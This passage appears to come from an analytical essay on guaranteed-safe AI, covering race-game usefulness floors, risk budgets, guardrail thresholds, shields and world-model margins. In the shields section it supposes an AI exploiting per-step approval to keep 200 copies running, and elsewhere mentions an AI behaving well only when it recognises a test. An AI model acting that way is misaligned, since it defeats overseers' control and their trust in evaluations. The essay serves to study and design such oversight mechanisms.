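This is a serious loss, though identifying a whole category of false rejections in advance is useful. The vaccine example suggests the category needs a better definition. A vaccine protects people from a pandemic, but the injection crosses the skin. A rule strict enough to exclude cancer treatment would seem to exclude vaccination too, leaving the AI to detect the virus and filter the air. Designers could exempt crossings the person consents to, but that exemption would also allow most cancer treatment. So Dalrymple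 may be too pessimistic about cancer or too optimistic about pandemics, depending on what counts as a violation.

A commenter on Kolly and Segerie's article raised examples outside medicine, asking how the approach would handle household robots, new software or a highly efficient factory that makes robots. The commenter found it implausible that anyone could prove such a factory safe, but thought running one was about the least an AI must do to be useful. If both judgments are right, no set of limits can make an AI provably safe and still leave it useful enough.

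### A game between two developers

How useful is useful enough? Appendix B of Dalrymple's 2024 thesis treats this as a problem in game theory. Two players, such as rival companies or countries, each choose a design. A player who chooses safe design uses powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. A player who chooses mainstream design accepts no such restriction. Winning the race with a mainstream AI that causes no accident is worth 1, and an accident leaves both players with 0. Dalrymple also assumes that

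- the probability of an accident is 0.6% under safe design and 50% under mainstream design;
- players with the same design are equally likely to win, but a safe player has only a 5% chance against a mainstream one;
- a player who loses to a working mainstream AI keeps 10% of the winner's value, while one who loses to a safe AI keeps at least 99%, because safe developers would share the benefits;
- safe design delivers a fraction α of the value that mainstream design would deliver without an accident.

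The fraction α combines two periods:

α = α₀(1 − γ^T) + γ^T.

For the first T years, safe AI delivers only a fraction α₀ of the value that unrestricted AI would. Dalrymple assumes that people use those years to end the period of acute danger and can then have the full value. He discounts later value by a factor γ per year, set at 1/1.0533 to match the American interest rate at the time, 5.33%. So γ^T is the share of all discounted value that arrives after year T.

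In Dalrymple's main case T is 10 years and α₀ is 16.9%. About 59.5% of the value arrives after the tenth year, so α = 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595, or about 0.66. The expected payoffs to a player are:

| | Other player chooses safe | Other player chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses safe** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| **Player chooses mainstream** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The 0.51 is what a player gets by racing against a safe opponent. The racer wins 95% of the time, but half of those wins end in an accident, which leaves 0.475. The other 0.03 or so comes from cases where the safe player wins and shares the benefits.

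If both players choose safe design, neither gains by switching alone, because the one who switched would get 0.51 instead of 0.66. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. Dalrymple hoped ARIA's programme could make mutual safety an equilibrium by showing that safe AI would be useful enough, soon enough. The thesis sets the target at more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value, with restrictions lasting less than 15 years.

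A chart in the thesis shows how far opinion would have to move. Dalrymple puts the perceived wait at the time at 30 years and the perceived value along the way at 3%. At those figures, both players would rather race than both be safe, so there is nothing to negotiate. With a shorter wait or more value along the way, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would prefer mutual safety but each does better by racing. At 13 years and 6%, the perception Dalrymple hoped a successful programme would produce, it becomes a stag hunt, in which each player does best to choose safety if the other does too.

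A commenter on *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, an online discussion of the thesis, called the target a "95% safety tax", doubted that it would tempt anyone, and suggested worldwide enforcement to stop bad actors from relaxing the constraints. The doubt is harder to answer than the 95% figure, which overstates the overall loss in Dalrymple's model because the 95% loss is temporary. If safe AI delivers 5% for 14 years and everything afterwards, α is about 0.51, so the overall loss is closer to half.

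### Deriving the usefulness floor

Dalrymple's thesis gives a target but does not derive a general minimum for α₀. The calculation below, which is not in the thesis, derives one from the parameters.

With α left as an unknown, a player who chooses safety against a safe opponent expects 0.989α. A player who races against a safe opponent expects 0.475 + 0.049α. Mutual safety is therefore stable when

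0.989α ≥ 0.475 + 0.049α, or α ≥ 0.505.

Substituting Dalrymple's formula for α gives the floor on the value that safe AI must deliver while the restrictions last:

α₀ ≥ (0.505 − γ^T) / (1 − γ^T).

For T = 10 the right-hand side is negative, so the floor is zero. Mutual safety would be stable even if safe AI delivered nothing for ten years, because 59.5% of the value arrives later and racing has a 50% chance of destroying it. The floor rises to about 9% for a 15-year restriction and 23% for a 20-year one. The thesis's target of 5% is enough for a restriction of up to about 14.2 years, but slightly too low for 15.

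The floor depends even more on the accident risk of mainstream AI. If that risk is p, α has to be at least about 1.01 × (1 − p), which gives these floors:

| Mainstream accident risk | 10 years of restriction | 15 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 9% | 23% |
| 30% | 28% | 46% | 55% |
| 10% | 78% | 83% | 86% |

Someone who thinks the risk is 50% can accept very strict backstops for a decade, but at 10% they would need safe AI to deliver more than three-quarters of the value of unrestricted AI over that decade. Below a risk of about 1.1%, no minimum level of usefulness is high enough to make the backstops acceptable, because the mainstream player almost always wins the race and so does better by racing even when safe AI is just as valuable.

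Dalrymple's 50% comes from a mathematical argument, not a measurement. The argument is about which probability to use when you know only that there are two outcomes and what each is worth, and the thesis calls the result "minimally confident". This is a reasonable way to represent ignorance, but many developers wouldn't accept the figure, and it is the main reason the floor is low.

The discount rate also matters a lot. At 1% a year, a rate the thesis also uses for the distant future, the ten-year floor for a 10% accident risk falls from 78% to about 5%, because the players care more about what comes after the restrictions. At 10% a year, the ten-year floor for a 50% risk rises from zero to about 20%. An impatient investor could therefore find a backstop too strict when a patient government with the same estimate of the danger would accept it.

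### Why clearing the floor may not be enough

Mutual racing is an equilibrium in the game, as well as mutual safety. If the other player races, a player who also races expects a payoff of 0.28, and one who chooses safety expects 0.08, so if both are racing, neither will stop alone. Making safe AI more useful does not change this, because the safe player nearly always loses and usually gets no chance to use its own AI. With Dalrymple's other parameters, mutual racing remains an equilibrium at every value of α unless the mainstream accident risk is at least about 89%.

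More usefulness can reduce the trust a player needs. With a ten-year restriction and a 50% accident risk, a player whose safe AI would deliver nothing in those ten years has to be about 70% sure that the other player will choose safety. At Dalrymple's 16.9% usefulness, the player has to be 57% sure, and at 28% usefulness, 50% sure. Even if safe AI gave up no value, the player would still need to be about 28% sure. A floor of zero is therefore a poor target for backstop designers, because it makes cooperation stable only between players who already trust each other. The commenter who wanted enforcement had good reason to.

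A single fraction also doesn't show which tasks the limits block. Suppose a government uses AI for 990 routine plans worth 1 unit each and ten emergency plans worth 400 units each. A set of backstops that approves every routine plan and rejects every emergency plan keeps about 20% of the total value, more than the 16.9% in Dalrymple's main case. It also approves 99% of the plans, so the measured rate of false rejection would be too low to reveal the problem. But it would reject every emergency plan during the epidemic, when the ministry is deciding whether to switch to an unrestricted AI.

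The promise of full value later also helps little in an emergency, since a vaccine that arrives in ten years is useless against this year's epidemic. If the later value drops out of the formula, α equals α₀, and the floor becomes 51% at a 50% accident risk and 91% at a 10% risk. The same figures apply to a backstop meant to be permanent, as a limit on self-replication might be. A ministry is not in a race between superpowers, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but they suggest setting a separate, higher floor for emergencies than for AI use as a whole.

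The floor also applies to all the restrictions together. Proofs may be too hard to find for some tasks, and deployment-specific properties will exclude some plans. If those restrictions leave 40% of the value and the backstops block half of that, users get 20%. The person setting the backstops therefore has to know how much value the other restrictions have already removed. If they have removed nearly all of it, nobody will use the system, even if the backstops are perfectly calibrated.

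### What share of work can people verify?

The largest of those other losses is probably work that nobody can verify. Critics raised this in the replies to Ammann's 2025 defence of the framework, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann had written that the approach was meant for AI capable enough to model and exploit human psychology. One critic strongly expected it to fail for such AI, unless the plan was not to build it, or to use it only where people could formally verify "soundness and uniqueness". Verifying uniqueness means proving that an answer is the only correct one, so that the AI can't hide a message in its choice between several. If the plan was to restrict the AI to such uses, the critic wanted an estimate of the fraction of economically valuable work they would cover.

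If people can verify tasks that carry a share s of the value, and the limits leave a fraction u of that, then α₀ is s × u. At a 50% accident risk and 15 years, if the limits block half the value of verifiable work, s would have to be at least 17% to meet the floor. At a 10% risk and ten years, s would have to be at least 78%, even if the limits never rejected a good plan.

A supporter in the same discussion pointed to rapid progress in AI theorem proving and verified software, which is a reason to expect the share to grow. Ammann's essay had argued that many narrow applications could add up to a wide reach, and that the necessary science exists for more of the valuable domains than people might think (how accurate their world models can be is a separate dispute). Neither argument is an estimate of the share. Another critic complained that advocates describe closed, well-understood domains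 when they argue that the approach is feasible, and all advanced AI when they argue that it is important.

For the programme, Dalrymple looked for applications that could each bring benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. If unrestricted AI were worth £1 trillion a year (an invented figure), 5% of that would be £50 billion, or a hundred applications worth £500 million each. That is possible, but one successful demonstration on an electricity grid would fall far short of it.

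The share can also fall while verification improves, because unrestricted AI improves as well. If the amount of verified software doubles while the total grows tenfold, the verified fraction shrinks. Ammann wrote in May 2026 that AI agents could produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and that the ability to check it had not kept pace.

### ARIA's change of course

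The programme had planned to hold a competition to choose and fund a dedicated team to develop AI specialised for the safeguarded workflow, but ARIA cancelled it shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, a November 2025 interview, Dalrymple explained that the most advanced general models had improved faster than expected, and that many of the necessary skills now seemed likely to appear in them without special funding. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for this work into tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

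A formally verified firewall to protect connections over the open internet became the leading candidate for a demonstration. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for links that once had their own wires, and AI is enabling more people to attack them. Dalrymple also wanted results sooner, and software gives quicker feedback than physical systems. A decade earlier, a programme at DARPA, the American defence research agency, had shown that formally verified software could be meaningfully secure.

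In a May 2026 thesis, Ammann aimed to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity and moving on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. In terms of the 2024 game, Ammann's doubt that people will agree on gatekeepers in time concerns trust more than usefulness. If players don't expect each other to choose safety, raising α₀ from 5% to 20% will not get them to cooperate.

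A verified firewall is useful to its owner whatever rival developers do, so the owner can adopt it without their agreement. Its usefulness floor is also much simpler, since it only has to be worth more to the power company than the firewall it replaces. But we can learn little from this about how strict a universal backstop can be, because a firewall does a well-defined job and has no reason to buy up filters or copy itself.

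Success could even make people less willing to accept universal backstops. Suppose that better-defended infrastructure cut the accident risk of mainstream AI from 50% to 30%. Everyone would be safer, but racing would also be less dangerous, so the minimum usefulness that a ten-year restriction must leave would rise from zero to 28%.

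## Choosing the acceptable risk and dividing it among decisions

Somebody has to choose the risk threshold ε that the verifier's bound must not exceed. When people can measure the possible benefit and loss on one scale, a simple formula gives ε. They can't do this for the worst losses, so society has to decide how much total risk it will tolerate, and somebody has to divide that total among thousands of plans.

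### The cost rule

Let B be the benefit of a plan if it is safe and L the loss if it is not, both compared with rejecting the plan. If the probability of harm is p, approving the plan is worth (1 − p)B − pL on average. This is positive when

p < B / (B + L).

Suppose the vaccine plan would save 50,000 lives if it goes well and kill 5 million people if it goes wrong. The threshold is then 50,000/5,050,000, or about 1%. Now suppose that a plan to shorten delivery routes puts the same 5 million people at risk for a benefit equivalent to saving five lives. Its threshold is about one in a million. No single ε suits both plans, because a limit of 1% could let the delivery plan run a risk 10,000 times too high, while a limit of one in a million would probably block the vaccine plan needlessly.

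The answer also depends on what happens after a rejection. If the ministry would turn to an unrestricted AI whose plan has a 3% chance of the same disaster, approving a plan with a 2% chance reduces the risk, even though 2% is above the threshold. But if a regulator accepts this argument, every applicant has a reason to threaten to do something more dangerous if rejected.

In the first version of his 2024 thesis, Dalrymple applied the cost rule to deployment: groups of stakeholders would make a go/no-go decision about each one, using the verified bounds to ensure that expected benefits exceed expected risks. The standard was stricter for the institution developing the AI, whose board was to release its work only if the expected benefits "substantially exceed" the risks. If "substantially" means ten to one, the threshold becomes B/(B + 10L), and the vaccine plan's threshold falls from 1% to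 0.1%.

### Losses that nobody can price

If L is infinite, as some people would say of extinction, the threshold is zero. No plan has exactly zero chance of contributing to extinction, so the rule rejects every plan.

A finite L doesn't help much if people disagree about it by many orders of magnitude. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, a plan that saves 50,000 lives can be allowed an extinction risk of about six in a million. If we also count 10¹⁶ future people (an invented figure), the limit falls to about five in a trillion. The moral question of whether to count future people therefore changes the requirement on the verifier by a factor of more than a million.

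Another problem is that small risks add up over many plans. Suppose each plan saves 1,000 lives and carries an extinction risk of 1,000 in 8 billion, which is the break-even point if only living people count. Ten thousand such plans a year would save about 10 million lives annually, but over a century they would also bring a 12% chance of extinction. This is a fair exchange under the cost rule, which is based on each plan's average result. But extinction can happen only once, so the results could not average out over repeated trials.

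The person applying the rule may also use the wrong L. A company that expects £1 billion from a plan, and can lose at most the £10 billion it is worth, would accept a risk of about 9%. If the disaster would cost everybody else £10 trillion, the acceptable risk is nearer 0.01%.

A fixed societal limit avoids most of these problems by capping the total probability of catastrophe over some period, whatever the benefits. Nobody has to put a value on extinction, and the risk can't build up unnoticed over 10,000 plans. But because the limit ignores benefits, it will sometimes reject a plan that nearly everyone would want. For harms that people can put a value on, such as a month's shortage of a medicine, the cost rule is still the better guide. A plan that could cause both kinds of harm should pass both tests.

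### What the published numbers measure

Proponents of the guaranteed-safe framework have offered two figures, and they measure different things.

Dalrymple's example specification sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the probability that the AI harms at least one person who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Any injury counts as harm. The limit applies to one AI controller for as long as the world model runs, and the formula has no unit of time. If the verifier rechecks a controller every day and it only just meets the limit each time, it could have up to a 3.6% chance of hurting somebody over a year.

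The other figure comes from the online discussion of the framework, where Dalrymple gave one catastrophic event per millennium as an example of a reasonable risk threshold. This is a rate of about 1 in 1,000 per year, and it counts only catastrophes. Dalrymple did not specify whether it covers one AI system or all the systems in the world. It makes more sense as a total for all systems, since a thousand systems that each caused one catastrophe per millennium would together cause one a year on average.

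So the figures of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 are not comparable, even though the first looks ten times stricter. Dalrymple's model of the race between two developers is a better comparison. It assumes a 0.6% chance of an accident under safe design. Spread over a ten-year restriction, that is about one accident in 1,700 years, close to the millennium figure.

The same model can be used to estimate roughly the value of a stricter limit on total risk. One catastrophe per millennium means about a 1% risk over ten years. Cutting this to 0.1% would raise the payoff from mutual safety by about 0.9%. In Dalrymple's main case, that would justify reducing the usefulness of safe AI during the restriction from 16.9% of the unrestricted value to about 15.4%, but no further. This reduction is small because the players in the model lose only the value they were competing for if there is an accident. Anyone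 who thinks extinction is worse than that should be willing to accept a larger reduction.

### From a total to a limit per decision

One catastrophe in 1,000 years is 10⁻³ per year. If gatekeepers approve 10,000 plans a year and each gets an equal share, the limit per plan is 10⁻³/10,000, or 10⁻⁷. The justification is the union bound:

P(at least one catastrophe) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ,

where pᵢ is the probability that plan i causes a catastrophe. The inequality holds whether or not the risks are independent. If they are, it is also very nearly exact, since 10,000 independent risks of 10⁻⁷ add up to 0.09995% instead of 0.1%. If the plans tend to fail together, the true total is lower and the limit is stricter than it needs to be. In the extreme case, where either all 10,000 plans fail or none does, the true total is only 10⁻⁷.

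The sum is valid only if each possible catastrophe is counted in at least one plan's pᵢ. Suppose two ministries each plan to buy 40% of the filters, and other users need 30%. Either purchase alone would leave enough for the other users, but both together would leave only 20%. If the verifier assesses each plan as if the other did not exist, neither probability includes the shortage. The verifier therefore has to assess each plan given everything that gatekeepers have already approved.

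Equal shares also depend on how people count plans. An operator whose plan has a risk of 10⁻⁵ could divide it into 100 steps of 10⁻⁷ and get every step approved. If the number of approvals grows to a million a year while the limit stays at 10⁻⁷, the total allowed risk rises to one catastrophe per decade, even though no plan has become more dangerous.

### Spending a budget unevenly

The union bound does not require equal shares of risk. A risk budget fixes only their sum, so the most valuable plans can have larger shares.

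Suppose 9,990 of the year's plans are routine, each worth 1 unit with a verified risk of at most 10⁻⁸. The other ten are emergency plans, each worth 1,000 units with a verified risk of at most 5 × 10⁻⁵. The routine plans add at most about 0.0001 to the total risk, and the emergency plans add at most 0.0005. The sum, 0.0006, is within the budget of 0.001, so every plan can go ahead. Under equal shares, all ten emergency plans would be rejected, because each has a risk bound 500 times the 10⁻⁷ allowed per plan. Society would then give up half the available value while using only about a tenth of the risk it had agreed to accept.

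If the budget can't cover every plan, a sensible allocator ranks them by benefit per unit of risk and approves them from the top until the budget runs out. This is close to the best possible choice as long as no plan uses much of the budget. For small risks, the cost rule approves a plan when B/p is greater than L, and the allocator does the same with the ratio at which the budget runs out in place of L. So a fixed limit still puts a value on the harm of a catastrophe, but people don't have to agree on that value beforehand.

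The allocator must choose without knowing what will come later in the year. If routine plans use up the risk budget by October and an epidemic begins in November, nothing is left for the vaccine plan, however valuable it is, so some of the budget has to stay in reserve. Operators will also learn to describe their plans as emergencies. A budget that limits only the yearly total would let one plan take the whole year's risk, which is unwise if the estimate for that plan might be wrong. Limiting the risk of each plan as well would address this last problem.

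### One threshold per release and one for the deployment

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues for judging risk case by case while the AI is running, partly because an AI that recognises a test has a temporary incentive to behave well. But judging each case separately does not limit the total risk across all cases.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds. The paper describes an AI trained only to estimate probabilities, with no reward for the effects of its answers. A guardrail releases or blocks each answer. The designers first describe a harmful event H in words. Two of the paper's examples are close to the backstops on replication and acquisition: the system copies itself to an external server, or the concentration of resources in one actor's hands exceeds a specified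 level.

The guardrail compares the log-odds of H if it releases the answer with the log-odds if it abstains. The log-odds of a probability p are

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

so an increase of 0.69 doubles the odds. The guardrail releases the answer only if

logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | abstain) < a,

where a is the threshold for a single release. The added probability that this permits depends heavily on how dangerous the world already is. With a at 0.1:

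| Probability of H if the AI abstains | Highest probability after release | Added probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1.1 in a million | about 1 in 10 million |
| 1% | 1.10% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 1 in 40 |

If a threshold allows an added risk of 10⁻⁷ in quiet times, it allows about 10,000 times as much when the background risk is 1%. That may be reasonable for an AI helping in an emergency, but it is incompatible with a budget that adds up probabilities. Keeping the added risk at 10⁻⁷ with a 1% background risk would require lowering a to about 0.00001.

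The second threshold limits how far the guarded system, over its whole deployment, may raise the log-odds of H above those of a system that always abstains. A mental-health chatbot shows why this is needed. Bengio and colleagues point out that it could probably cause severe harm to many healthy users only by influencing them gradually over a long period, in which the guardrail passes every turn of the conversation as safe.

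The two thresholds also use different probabilities. The guardrail uses the trained AI's own estimates for each release, while the deployment threshold uses the probability that perfect reasoning from the training data would give. Nobody can compute that probability exactly, so the deployment threshold is a standard for a safety argument and the guardrail can't measure against it directly.

Meeting the first threshold does not guarantee meeting the second. Bengio and colleagues say that designers of a real system would have to establish how the increases from single releases combine. If they simply added up, a deployment allowed to double the odds of H over 10,000 releases could permit an increase of only about 0.00007 per release. Designers could then choose between a fixed limit like this and a running budget. The paper leaves to future work when a budget should reset and whether the threshold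 should change over time. Resets need care because an operator could use up one year's budget in December and the next year's in January.

A less obvious drawback of a stricter deployment threshold is that the paper's main theorem may give less assurance that training has avoided "dangerous" AIs. The theorem bounds the probability that training produces such an AI, meaning one that exceeds the deployment threshold, and a lower threshold puts more possible AIs in that category.

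All of this assumes that abstaining is the cautious choice. For a ministry in an epidemic, abstaining is itself risky. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the right threshold in such cases needs a separate analysis.

### When every option is risky

Research on shields, which are components that block unsafe actions at run time, has dealt with this problem more directly. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, compares two ways to set a shield's threshold λ, using the highest achievable probability of avoiding harm after each action.

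An absolute shield allows an action if its probability of avoiding harm is at least λ. A relative shield allows it if that probability is at least λ times that of the safest available action. Suppose λ is 0.6 and the safest action has a 0.75 chance of avoiding harm. The absolute shield requires a probability of at least 0.6, and the relative shield requires at least 0.6 × 0.75, or 0.45. The relative shield is always at least as permissive as the absolute one, because the safest action's probability can't exceed 1.

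Now suppose the situation gets worse and even the safest action has only a 0.5 chance of avoiding harm. No action meets the absolute limit of 0.6. Cano Córdoba says the system should then take the safest action, which leaves it no choice. The relative shield still allows any action with at least a 0.3 chance of avoiding harm, so the system can keep pursuing its task but may accept a 70% chance of harm. An absolute limit therefore restricts the AI most when the situation is most dangerous, while a relative limit always leaves it some room to act.

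For a backstop against catastrophe, the numbers are much closer to 1. If the safest option avoids harm with probability s, a relative shield permits an extra risk of (1 − λ)s compared with that option. When s is close to 1, this is about 1 − λ. Setting λ at 0.9999999 would thus allow each decision an extra risk of roughly 10⁻⁷, the equal share calculated above. A relative shield can therefore fit into a risk budget, but the budget then covers only the risk added to that of the safest option. In an epidemic, the safest option may be a modest vaccine programme rather than doing nothing.

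Neither kind of shield limits the total risk across decisions. In an example from Cano Córdoba, an agent chooses between two actions. Suppose the cautious action ends in disaster 1% of the time and otherwise in permanent safety, while the risky action ends in disaster 10% of the time and otherwise returns the agent to where it started. A relative shield with λ at 0.9 allows the risky action because the agent has a 90% chance of returning and could then take the cautious action. That gives it an 89.1% chance of avoiding disaster, exactly 0.9 times the best available chance of 99%. But the agent can choose the risky action again each time it returns. If it always does, its chance of having avoided disaster falls to 35% after ten rounds, and disaster is eventually certain.

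The shield approves each step on the assumption that the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards. An AI could use the same reasoning each day to keep its 200 copies running, because it could always shut them down tomorrow. The remedy is to require the agent's overall probability of avoiding harm to stay above λ. Cano Córdoba notes that this would mean changing how researchers define shields, because nobody can check such a requirement by looking at one course of events at a time.

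Avoiding situations where every option is risky is better still. Dalrymple describes a design in which the verifier checks, before each action, that a simple backup controller could very probably still bring the system to safety afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over, and it will very probably succeed because the previous step passed the same check. The backup is designed only for safety, so it may do nothing useful. In the vaccine plan, it might finish the current batches, stop all purchases and shut down the copies. This design works only if a safe state exists to begin with, so it can't help a ministry whose epidemic started before the AI was switched on.

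### A limit to satisfy, not a quantity to minimise

A backstop with a risk threshold of 10⁻⁷ should treat a plan with a risk of 10⁻⁸ and a plan with a risk of 10⁻¹² as equally acceptable. If the AI had to make risk as small as possible, it would never finish, because it could always buy a few more filters in case some were faulty or restrict people's movements a little further. For this reason, the guaranteed-safe framework rules out specifications based on a score with no upper bound. It must be possible for a plan to satisfy the specification completely, so that the AI has no reason to keep reducing risk.

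A critic in the online discussion of the framework doubted that this would be enough. The critic argued that if an AI has to be sufficiently cautious under many possible definitions of safety, it will either do nothing or lock the world into some "least harmful" path. That path may not be good, because safety specifications don't describe what people want.

Dalrymple replied that such lock-in could happen if researchers built the framework to handle causes and decisions in the wrong way. But meeting a reasonable threshold, such as one catastrophe per millennium, doesn't require locking the world into one path, which removes far more uncertainty about the future than necessary. Dalrymple proposed an objective that would penalise removing more uncertainty than needed. The designers would take the range of futures in the world model and keep only those in which the goal is met. The AI would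 then have to make the actual range of outcomes as similar as possible to this filtered range.

Suppose the model contains a million equally likely futures, and the goal is only to avoid the 10,000 that are catastrophic. An AI that avoids those and leaves the other 990,000 equally likely matches the target, so its penalty is zero. An AI that forces a single safe future has a penalty of ln 990,000, or about 13.8, using the standard measure of how far one probability distribution diverges from another. As a further safeguard, Dalrymple suggested giving the AI goals that expire after a set time.

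The critic answered each of these points. Most ways of staying below one catastrophe per millennium might still be highly undesirable. Penalising extra certainty could backfire, because the specification leaves out many things that people want to be nearly certain. And a goal that expires seems to guarantee nothing about what happens afterwards.

The first objection is correct, but it applies to any backstop, because a threshold only excludes plans and something else has to choose a good one from those that remain. Dalrymple's objective is more specific, and the objection about extra certainty does count against it. In the example, the AI gets no credit for making the *better* safe futures more likely unless the goal includes what makes them better.

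Risk budgets can bring back the pressure to minimise risk. If one plan's unused risk can be transferred to another, an AI that makes both plans has a reason to keep reducing the first plan's risk, perhaps by controlling more of its surroundings. To prevent this, people or a separate system should allocate the budget, and the planning AI should gain nothing from staying below its limit.

### Who should choose the number

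How much risk of catastrophe to accept is a value judgement that no calculation can settle. Bengio and colleagues leave the designer to define the harmful event and set the deployment threshold, and they call both normative choices. They add that a definition of harm that could withstand pressure from a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

ARIA's programme wanted a wider group to decide. In Dalrymple's design, "collective deliberation" feeds into a dialogue about risks and benefits, an AI model turns the results into proposed numerical specifications, and people review every change. The revised thesis warns that AI systems that reliably obey any specification create a danger of their own, because the specification may not reflect everyone it affects. Dalrymple therefore planned to fund two to four social-science teams to develop ways for diverse groups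 to set acceptable risk thresholds and hold the technology's users to account. In May 2026, Ammann still listed the legitimacy of these choices among the programme's open challenges. The aim is specifications defensibly close to what the people affected would endorse on reflection.

Even if every group states its preferred threshold honestly, someone has to combine the answers. Suppose three groups would accept annual risks of 10⁻³, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷. The ordinary average is about 3 × 10⁻⁴, which depends almost entirely on the most tolerant group. Averaging the exponents gives 10⁻⁵, and giving every group a veto gives 10⁻⁷. The highest result is more than 3,000 times the lowest, so the choice of method matters as much as the deliberation.

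Both ARIA theses suggest using bargaining solutions, which are mathematical rules for dividing the gains from an agreement. The best known, due to John Nash, picks the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without a deal. The result depends on what happens if talks fail. The most cautious group bargains from a weak position if the alternative is unrestricted AI, because it has the most to lose, while the group that most wants the benefits is in the weak position if the alternative is no AI at all.

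Few people have a settled preference between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷, and Ammann expects information about attitudes to risk to be partial and uncertain. Organisers could instead ask about whole-society rates, such as one catastrophe per century or per millennium, and let specialists divide the chosen rate among plans. The organisers would still have to decide who represents absent people who bear the risk, such as patients abroad who need the medicine made with the same filters. It would also help to agree on the threshold and any emergency reserve in advance, because a ministry that sets its threshold during an epidemic will be tempted to choose one that lets its own plan pass.

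Countries may also choose their acceptable risk separately. If ten countries each allow their own AI one global catastrophe per millennium, the world has accepted one per century, although no country chose that figure.

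## Setting the margin for an imperfect world model

The verifier's bounds assume that its world model is correct, but any model of a country's medicine supply will be wrong somewhere. To allow for this, a regulator who would accept a real risk of one in a thousand might approve only plans whose risk the verifier can bound at one in a million. The right margin depends on what the model might be wrong about and whether anyone can estimate how likely those errors are.

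### Uncertainty with and without probabilities

Virologists who have years of records on a virus can give a reasonable probability that it will mutate before spring. Nobody has similar records for predicting whether a neighbouring government is about to stockpile filters in secret. Economists call cases like the stockpile Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. People know roughly what could happen but have no sound basis for saying how likely it is.

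*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* asks for world models that handle both kinds of uncertainty. For Knightian uncertainty it suggests nondeterminism, which in computer science means a model lists several possible behaviours without giving their probabilities. The verifier must check the plan against all of them. The paper recommends this for human behaviour in particular, because it is probably not possible to build a model of people that is both highly accurate and readable.

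Suppose there are 100 filters for sale and the other users will need either 30 or 80. If officials have good evidence that the higher figure has a 5% probability, an order for 40 filters carries a 5% risk of a shortage. If they have no basis for a probability, the order has to leave enough in both cases, so the AI can buy only 20. If they had assumed the lower figure, it could have bought 70. The margin therefore reduces the order by 50 filters, and if the other users need only 30, a lot of vaccine is lost needlessly.

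Dalrymple's original plan combined the two treatments. As Kolly and Segerie describe it, the world model would hold a set of probability distributions instead of just one, an idea from a theory called infra-Bayesianism. Such a model might put the chance of a late delivery between 2% and 10%. The verifier would use 10% when a delay is dangerous and 2% when it would help.

Someone still has to decide how to treat each unknown. Inventing a probability makes a bound look more exact than it is, while giving only a range leaves out evidence that people have.

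### Average, worst case or trimmed worst case

Often the doubt concerns the whole model. Suppose the harm in question is a shortage that halts production of an essential medicine, and the ministry's analysts have three models of the filter market:

| Model | Weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Full records: the sales records cover every user | 0.90 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Under-reporting: hospitals need more than they report | 0.09 | 10⁻⁴ |
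| Hidden user: a subcontractor for the medicine uses the filter but is missing from the records | 0.01 | 10⁻¹ |

The weights are the analysts' probabilities that each model is right. One way to combine the models is to average the harm probabilities using these weights:

0.90 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.09 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.01 × 10⁻¹ ≈ 0.00101.

Another option is to take the worst figure from any plausible model, which is 0.1. A compromise is to drop the least credible models, then take the worst figure from the rest. If the analysts drop every model with a weight below 5%, this trimmed worst case is 10⁻⁴.

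With a threshold of 10⁻³, the plan narrowly fails under the average, fails by a factor of 100 under the worst case, and passes comfortably under the trimmed worst case. Compared with trusting the full-records model alone, averaging multiplies the estimated risk by about 1,000, trimming by 100 and the worst case by 100,000. Choosing a rule therefore implicitly sets the margin.

Averaging gives the correct probability of harm if the weights are right, but here the hidden-user model contributes 99% of the total. Halving its weight to 0.005 lowers the average to about 0.0005, and the plan passes. Even a weight of 0.0099 would be low enough. The verdict therefore depends on the exact weight, and no analyst can reliably tell 1% from 0.99%, or even from 0.5%.

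The worst-case rule doesn't need weights, but someone still has to decide which models are plausible. Anyone can write down a model in which buying filters ends in disaster, so without a standard for including models, the rule will reject every plan.

Trimming avoids that, but the result can change sharply with the choice of cut-off. If the analysts drop only models weighted below 0.5%, the hidden-user model stays in and the figure rises from 10⁻⁴ to 0.1. The result also depends on how they divide the models. Suppose they split the hidden-user model into ten versions weighted 0.1% each, one for each subcontractor that might be using the filter. All ten would then be dropped, although their combined weight is unchanged. Averaging gives the same answer however the analysts divide the models.

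### Models that can fail at each step

A long plan gives the world model many chances to be wrong. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* offers a simple calculation for this. Suppose that the chance of the model being wrong is at most ε at each of n steps, and that the verifier has proved the plan safe relative to the model. Then the plan is safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Here ε is the model's error rate per step, not the risk threshold. If the vaccine plan involves 10,000 orders and deliveries and ε is 10⁻⁴, the bound is about 37%. A model that is right 99.99% of the time therefore can't guarantee even a 50% chance that the whole plan is safe.

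The 37% is only a lower bound. There is up to a 63% chance that the model will be wrong somewhere, and the proof gives no protection after that, but most errors about a delivery do no harm. An analyst who could show that at most one error in 1,000 leads to a halted medicine could bring the upper bound on the risk back below 10⁻³, but would need separate evidence for that claim.

The formula also assumes that the error rate at each step stays below ε given that all earlier steps went well. If the analysts know only the overall error rate for each step, the most they can guarantee is 1 − nε, which is zero here.

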